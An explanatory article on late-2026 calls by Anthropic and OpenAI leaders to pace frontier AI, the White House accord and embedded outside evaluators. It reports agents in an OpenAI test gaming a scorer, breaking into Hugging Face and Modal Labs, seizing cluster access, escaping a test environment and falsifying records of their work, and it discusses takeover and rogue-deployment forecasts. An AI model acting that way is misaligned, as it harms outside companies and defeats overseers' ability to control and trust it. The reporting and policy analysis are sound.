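# The Anthropic and OpenAI chief executives' calls to rein in advanced AI, late 2026

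## What the two chief executives asked for, and the terms needed to follow it

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading artificial intelligence companies each called for limits on the development of the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was the first to publish, with an essay of more than 4,000 words, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Hours later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, its president, published a short post, *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to AI, four years earlier to the day.

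Amodei asked the US Congress for a law requiring leading AI companies to assess and test their models, admit outside evaluators, and wait before using a new model to build the next one. The law would also let the government block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Altman and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Those limits could loosen over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

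Amodei asks for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He set out the idea earlier in the autumn, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman agreed with him within hours. Neither chief executive is asking for a halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because the world would lose the benefits. Altman and Brockman write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

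The press took the November texts as a renewed call. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), VandeHei and Allen wrote on 2 December that the companies were "once again" begging someone to slow or stop them, and noted that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought no new laws and no real enforcement. "Begging" is the columnists' word, and neither text goes as far as asking for a stop. In China, 凤凰网 also presented the two texts as a repeated appeal to lawmakers and the industry in *人类可能控制不住AI了，两大巨头接连发出警告* (2026), under a headline warning that humans may be unable to control AI.

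### The companies

Anthropic makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Amodei, one of its founders, began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq exchange eleven days before his essay appeared, after an $81 billion initial public offering, the largest on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and describes its mission as ensuring that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity.

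Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier labs, companies that train frontier models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Google DeepMind is also a frontier lab, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis also spoke up on 30 November, supporting a British proposal for a global pact.

Amodei estimates that US companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to twelve months. A lab that slows down alone can therefore lose its place quickly, so Amodei, Altman and Brockman all ask for rules that cover everyone. Amodei would set those rules by law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Altman and Brockman would start with an agreement among the labs, so that the cautious ones do not fall behind.

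### From training to release

A frontier model passes through several stages, and the proposals differ over which of them a limit should cover.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Computers process an enormous amount of text and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts well what comes next. The model can then continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant until engineers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, set it tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, and reinforce whatever led to success. This stage can also introduce faults, because a careless scoring system will reinforce a shortcut as readily as a real solution.

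The company then uses the model internally, often well before anyone outside sees it. Staff test it for dangerous abilities and use it to write code and run experiments, some of them for the next model. Public release comes last, through an app, through paid access for software developers or, at some companies, as weights that anyone can download.

Rules that applied only at release would miss a good deal that happens earlier. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards in September and reached the internet without permission. On the day the two essays appeared, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many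 employees at both companies think it is no longer safe to release their most powerful internal models.

Amodei's outline accordingly reaches back to the start of training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, sorts the proposed rules from the steps that Anthropic has taken without waiting for a law, and both fall into place by stage:

| Stage | What Amodei wants in law | What Anthropic has done on its own |
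|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and further training | A risk assessment when training starts; power to block training | Put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest |
| Internal use | A risk assessment when use starts; a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve the next | A 14-day wait, as an experiment |
| Public release | Mandatory testing; power to block release | Paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |

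It is harder to tell at what stage of development OpenAI's proposal would apply. Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable a model is, whatever a company then does with it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so a limit on perplexity would most naturally apply at that stage, before there is a finished model to test or sell. But they also want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is hard to judge until someone has watched the model at work.

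### Alignment, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to make a failing software test pass. An aligned agent would fix the fault, but a misaligned one might delete the test and leave the fault in place. That would be a nuisance in a small program, but the same habit in an agent that runs a hospital's computers could hurt people.

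Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs have long beaten the best human players, but only at chess. A superintelligent system would have a similar advantage in medicine, law, engineering and most other fields. If it proposed a design for a national power grid, the best engineers might not be able to tell whether the design was sound.

Altman and Brockman worry about that inability to check. Even if an AI were perfectly aligned, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Amodei puts more weight on how developers build a model. He thinks the danger of losing control of it depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, the risks can become very small. This probably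 explains a good part of why Amodei wants supervision of the labs while Altman and Brockman want a ceiling on what the labs build.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the use of AI models to build better AI models. For example, a lab's model might rewrite the training software to run a fifth faster. The lab uses the time saved to train a stronger successor, the successor finds an improvement the first model would have missed, and the cycle repeats. Parekh divides the process into stages. At first, people design the experiments, write the code and grade the results, with AI helping. Later, AI does most of that work under human supervision. Finally, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with no person involved. Parekh thinks the industry is now in the middle of that progression.

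Writers use the term RSI differently. Parekh reserves it for the final stage, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. Amodei also uses it for AI's growing part in building its successors, and he wrote in September that RSI in this sense was already starting to happen across the industry. He calls the final stage "full" RSI, which he wants the waiting period to prevent.

### How fast the models are improving

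The most widely quoted measure of the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, largely in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has a horizon of two hours, it completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. (How long the model itself runs does not enter into it.)

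*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR's original trend, from 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

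METR's estimate of the doubling time is much more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but it matters less for recent progress, which is well above 30 minutes.

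Another objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time-horizon estimates on METR's scale with what OpenAI and Google record when their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a reason to doubt that a 27-hour horizon means AI can now do three days of any researcher's job.

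There is also evidence from inside Anthropic, which invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Naam's complaint about tidy test tasks applies less to this estimate, because it concerns a company's actual progress. But outsiders cannot check much of it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

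### Timeline, July to December 2026

- **July:** 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sign a joint letter, one of the earlier calls on which OpenAI's proposal builds.
- **26 August:** METR publishes its investigation of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside targets, among them the AI company Hugging Face.
- **September:** OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escapes from its test environment.
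- **September:** Altman urges the UN Security Council to back shared standards for frontier AI.
- **12 September:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; the four biggest labs endorse a slower pace within nine hours, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
- **14 September:** President Donald Trump calls fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax".
- **29 September:** The labs sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
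- **6 October:** Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that limits on how smart models may become were the talk of The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley.
- **3 November:** Democrats win the US midterm elections, which improves the prospects of AI safety legislation.
- **5 November:** METR reports that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.
- **19 November:** Anthropic's shares begin trading.
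- **20 November:** METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.
- **Late November:** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a basis for shared limits and publishes the scores of OpenAI's models.
- **24 November:** The news site Axios reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees consider their strongest internal models unsafe to release.
- **30 November:** Amodei publishes his second essay and announces the training delay.
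- **30 November:** Altman and Brockman publish their proposal a few hours later.
- **2 December:** VandeHei and Allen describe the two texts as a repeated plea for limits, with no new law yet in place.

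## The September call and the incident behind it

Anthropic's founders have long argued that a company can build AI carefully, succeed commercially and push its rivals to compete on safety. Amodei still held that view when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, but two developments had convinced him that this approach was not enough unless the whole industry slowed down.

One development that alarmed Amodei was the speed of AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He cited accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had published about themselves, which outsiders could do little to check. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed has since given the claim stronger support. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, called that assessment the most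 important update on AI risk in a couple of years, as Häggström (2026) recounts in *Crunch time is now more than ever*. She ranked it well above the other development that had alarmed Amodei, a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked companies that nobody had asked them to interact with.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. It had mistakenly given some of them tasks with no solution, and those agents came across one another while looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 of them joined an attack that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

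These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI let the three work on its premises for six days, and they took no payment for the work.

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026) reports that investigators found the agents had broken into Hugging Face mostly for clues to how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. In fact, the scorer never checked those records. Many observers, including Platformer's columnist, had assumed that the agents broke in to get the test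 answers.

The agents' written reasoning makes this more troubling than an ordinary break-in. Many wrote that attacking an outside company was outside their assignment, but continued because it would help their peers. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Some agents ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others. A search of the material found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human to misconduct, and none that did. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsification they saw was all small in scale, but labs rely on such records to reconstruct an incident.

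Amodei wrote that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. The agents also got into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In a potentially more serious episode between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, by the company's own account. The investigators did not cover that episode, and OpenAI has disclosed little about it.

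The investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the AI models that had taken part in the attack, to sort it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the AI helpers also sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong. The numbers are therefore estimates. The attack itself is not in doubt, since OpenAI disclosed it in July.

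Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, rejecting the idea that the problem was limited to one careless company. Some outside evidence supports him. Platformer cites a study in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that by September no lab could guarantee that its agents would not swarm and escape a test.

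### The forecast of an internet takeover

The incident led Amodei to worry that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to clear. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Counting from the day he published, the period runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

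Amodei's forecast could still be right if the year passed without an incident, because he predicted what a swarm could do if it were as misaligned as the one in July, and labs might have such models and keep them contained. A controlled test would be more informative. Evaluators could build a sealed imitation of a large network, have skilled people defend it, and measure how much a swarm captures and whether it keeps control once the defenders respond. If the best models of September 2027 failed badly at this, Amodei would have been wrong. A real incident in which agents spread from company to company and survived attempts to remove them would strongly support his forecast.

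The July attack offers some evidence both for and against the idea that a swarm of agents could keep control of the internet. The attack had weakened by 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators whom Wijk and colleagues identified. A swarm that stops when its computing budget runs out cannot keep control. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Platformer quotes, pointed to signs that the agents had set up a fleet of self-restarting programs on Hugging Face's machines, which would be at least a rudimentary form of persistence.

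If the pace METR reported in November holds, time horizons will grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. But METR's tasks are mostly software work in which nobody opposes the model. Taking over the internet would mean beating thousands of separate security teams, many with AI of their own. The step from one company to the entire internet looks much larger than tenfold, and Amodei did not explain how a swarm would make it.

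In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account of the investigation, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able, within about six months of late August, to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running in secret inside an AI company. Her forecast is the more plausible of the two because such agents would have to beat only one company's defences, from the inside, and the July agents had already gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. It is also the more worrying in one respect, because the rogue copies could then draw in the company's newer and stronger models.

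### The staff letter of July

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. A week later, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, from which Amodei's essay later took its name. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported the count on the first day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the signatories' employers. The number of signatories passed 1,200 the next day and reached nearly 1,400 by the end of August.

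In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all AI developers at once, which the world lacks. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society might need more time, they argued, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, and were not yet asking anyone to do so.

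Many of the people who direct the research signed the letter, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories did not all want the same thing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a personal comment that he hoped labs would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further than the joint text and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

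Over the next six weeks, some of the signatories went from wanting the option to slow down to wanting an actual slowdown. Pachocki wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. Amodei's essay followed within days.

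### The three steps

Amodei set out a plan in three steps, and wrote that they need not come strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outside assessors, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
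2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this needs government support, because the law makes certain kinds of agreement between companies difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** The US and other democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

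Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors, and called on governments to require the same of them. It made no unilateral commitment to slow down. An evaluator can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but Anthropic had not yet said how much it would slow down, or when.

Part of Amodei's case for evaluators is that Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). As a precedent, he cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That is a fair criticism of the voluntary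 version, in which a lab could ignore its evaluators and face only embarrassment, but it applies less to the version Amodei wanted governments to impose. On the day the essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, also called for a national law with the power to block unsafe models.

The second step was the vaguest, and it is the only one that would slow AI progress. "Limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" could mean a ceiling on computing power, a fixed gap between models or a test that each model has to pass, and these limits would have quite different effects. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing meant in practice. Leicht warned that until someone defines it, opponents will attack proposals that nobody has made and supporters will promise benefits that never arrive.

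### How the other executives answered

Altman gave the most substantial reply. In a post that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*, he wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's largest rival thus matched its only unilateral promise. Altman had already said on a podcast in July that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

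Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" but added no commitment. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had stated his position publicly before the essay appeared. In a comment on the July letter, Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, named him as one of the AI leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down, a weaker position than Amodei's demand to slow down now. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

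### What the extra time would buy

People have proposed pausing AI since at least 2023, when an open letter called for a halt to giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what researchers would do with it. His argument that things are different now has three premises. Researchers can learn about alignment from today's models in a way that they could not from those of 2023. They would make good use of an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. And if the labs slow down together, none of them has to fall behind.

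The first premise is the strongest. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The July attack is a good example of the change. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts of agents cooperating, cheating and covering their tracks, and no one could have collected such material three years earlier.

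It is less clear how much researchers can learn from it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, points to Amodei's acknowledgment that they still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. That could mean quick gains are likely, because so much remains to be found, or that there is a long way to go. A method that keeps today's agents honest might also fail on a much more capable model that can recognise the method and work around it. As stand-ins for such models, today's may be closer to mice than to bacteria, but many treatments that work in mice fail in people.

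On the second premise, Amodei claimed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. These positions are compatible, because a risk can fall a great deal and still be large. But in November Amodei wrote that the risks could become very small, which conflicts with Lifland's view.

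Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also for the AI Futures Project, studied a cap on research compute, the computing power that a lab uses to make its models more capable. They roughly estimate that a severe cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. Nobody can check the estimate yet, but it suggests that gaining the "year or two" in Amodei's argument would require much more than postponing a few releases.

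The third premise addresses the problem that the July signatories described, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab gains if it keeps racing while the others slow, so all of them race. Under a joint limit, a lab can be cautious without falling behind, provided that each lab can see that the others are complying. Amodei's plan therefore puts the evaluators first. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) suggests that the labs might gain from a slower pace, because it would give them time to deal with the overhangs that rapid advances leave behind. If so, the premise is stronger than it looks, but outsiders have more reason to ask whose interests the slowdown serves.

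Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the United States' lead in AI, but he also estimated that this lead is seldom more than a year. A slowdown of a year or two would use it up unless Chinese developers, who are outside the agreement, also slowed down or were held back by export controls on advanced chips, which Heck called for on the same day. The premise therefore holds among American labs but depends heavily on the plan's third step, the one least within Amodei's power.

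Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Amodei's proposal to slow down is too timid. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Amodei proposes slowing to about 50 km/h, while Häggström thinks the only sane response is to stop the car. After the second essay, he decided that 50 had been too generous and raised his estimate of Amodei's proposed speed to 85 km/h, as he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He also rejects waiting for competitors, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome.

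The comparison is effective, but it depends on the fog never lifting. Slowing down is reasonable if the driver can use the extra time to find out where the edge is, and Amodei expects alignment research to do this. Häggström's objection is therefore strongest if the second premise fails. It also does not address Amodei's main reason for refusing to stop, which is that the other drivers might keep going.

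In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao (2026) supports pacing as a way to make AI progress faster. His slogan, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about people who rush, fumble and lose more time than they saved. OpenAI's summer fits the slogan. The company had to pause training after the July attack, and in August it said it would slow work on its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. More care in the spring might have saved it time.

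This argument is useful with people who want AI as soon as possible, but it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's. He wants critical capabilities to arrive later so that researchers have longer to prepare. If pacing made AI progress faster overall, those capabilities would arrive sooner, and researchers would lose the extra year or two. Rao's slogan is most convincing for small delays that prevent expensive accidents. A slowdown long enough to satisfy Lifland, let alone Häggström, would certainly delay AI, so the danger would have to justify it.

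## The White House accord and outside evaluators inside the labs

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that includes a page of signatures. In it, the leading American labs made a joint promise that covered part of the first step in Amodei's essay. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The six companies did not include Microsoft or Amazon, which also train large models, or any Chinese developer.

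The accord covers today's frontier models, despite its name. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the accord uses the new term.

### What the companies promised

Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that the models do not hack or enter computer systems in ways nobody intended.
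2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside the test, and these cases clearly prompted the wording about hacking.

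Large companies oversee their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board audit committee. But financial auditors work to detailed published standards, and American law punishes executives who mislead them. AI auditors have no such standards yet and no such law. None of the four layers includes a government agency, so only the company's own staff, its directors and an outside firm check compliance.

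The signatories took on no new legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

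The accord also sets no limit on pace. A lab could triple the speed of its research and still comply, as long as its controls worked. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The summary is blunt but fair, because the accord adopts the checks in Amodei's plan but not the slowdown. In November Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. That is generous, because an auditor who visited once a year might satisfy the third layer.

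### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, when a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, they may depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

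Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. The July attack on Hugging Face still supports the conclusion, because the attack began in OpenAI's own testing and someone who examined only the finished model could have missed it.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said the access should let evaluators watch a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, talk directly to employees and look for blind spots. The consulting firm Accenture will do this through its AI business, Faculty, and will also attack models to find weaknesses. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

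METR's arrangement is further along. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that access was not enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

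Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. This improves on the earlier terms, under which Anthropic had the right to block all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of the company's August report on the dangers of its models. Anthropic did not use that right, and it removed nothing from the review.

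OpenAI promised the same kind of access in September and has since published principles for outside assessments, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites as a sign of progress. Google and Meta have done less publicly so far, though both gave METR access to internal models early in the year.

How to pay for outside evaluation is an unsolved problem. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it. Yet, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, it will pay Accenture, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and finding a popular model unsafe to use would be awkward for that business. METR took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic, only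 free use of the models, and it reported in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Insider access also makes evaluators a target. Earlier this year attackers stole one of METR's keys to public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but attackers could steal much more from an evaluator with access to a lab's unreleased work.

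### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei's precedent from banking resembles METR's arrangement from day to day, but the powers behind the two are very different:

| | US bank supervisors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends them | A government agency | A nonprofit, with Anthropic's agreement |
| What gives them access | The law | The agreement with the company |
| Who sees the findings | The bank and the agency, mostly in confidence | The public, after any redactions |
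| What can follow | The agency can fine the bank, remove managers or limit its growth | METR can publish |

The closest thing in banking to pacing is a regulator's power to limit a bank's growth. In 2018, after a series of scandals, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its controls, and the restriction lasted until 2025. METR could similarly conclude that a lab's safeguards had fallen behind its models, but it could not make the lab wait.

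In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic could take away any authority it has, and it is too close to the labs. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under review would have to step aside from the audit.

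Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and giving up the veto addresses some of the concern about authority. The complaint about closeness is harder to dismiss. Few people can assess a frontier model well, and many of them have worked together, so a rule as strict as the accountants' would exclude some of the most competent. Accenture may have fewer personal ties to the labs, but Anthropic is paying it.

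METR has one advantage over bank supervisors, who generally may not tell the public what is wrong with a bank. But supervisors can impose penalties, so they can put pressure on a bank without publicity. Even with those powers, they failed to get Silicon Valley Bank to fix known weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023. An embedded evaluator has little besides publicity to put pressure on a company, and every redaction reduces that pressure.

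### What outside reviewers have found

METR began with a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the labs might act against their developers' wishes. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Apart from exceptions that METR listed, the companies withheld nothing from readers that was important to its conclusions. The four competitors had accepted this kind of scrutiny months before Amodei's essay.

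In October METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and OpenAI then widened its coverage.

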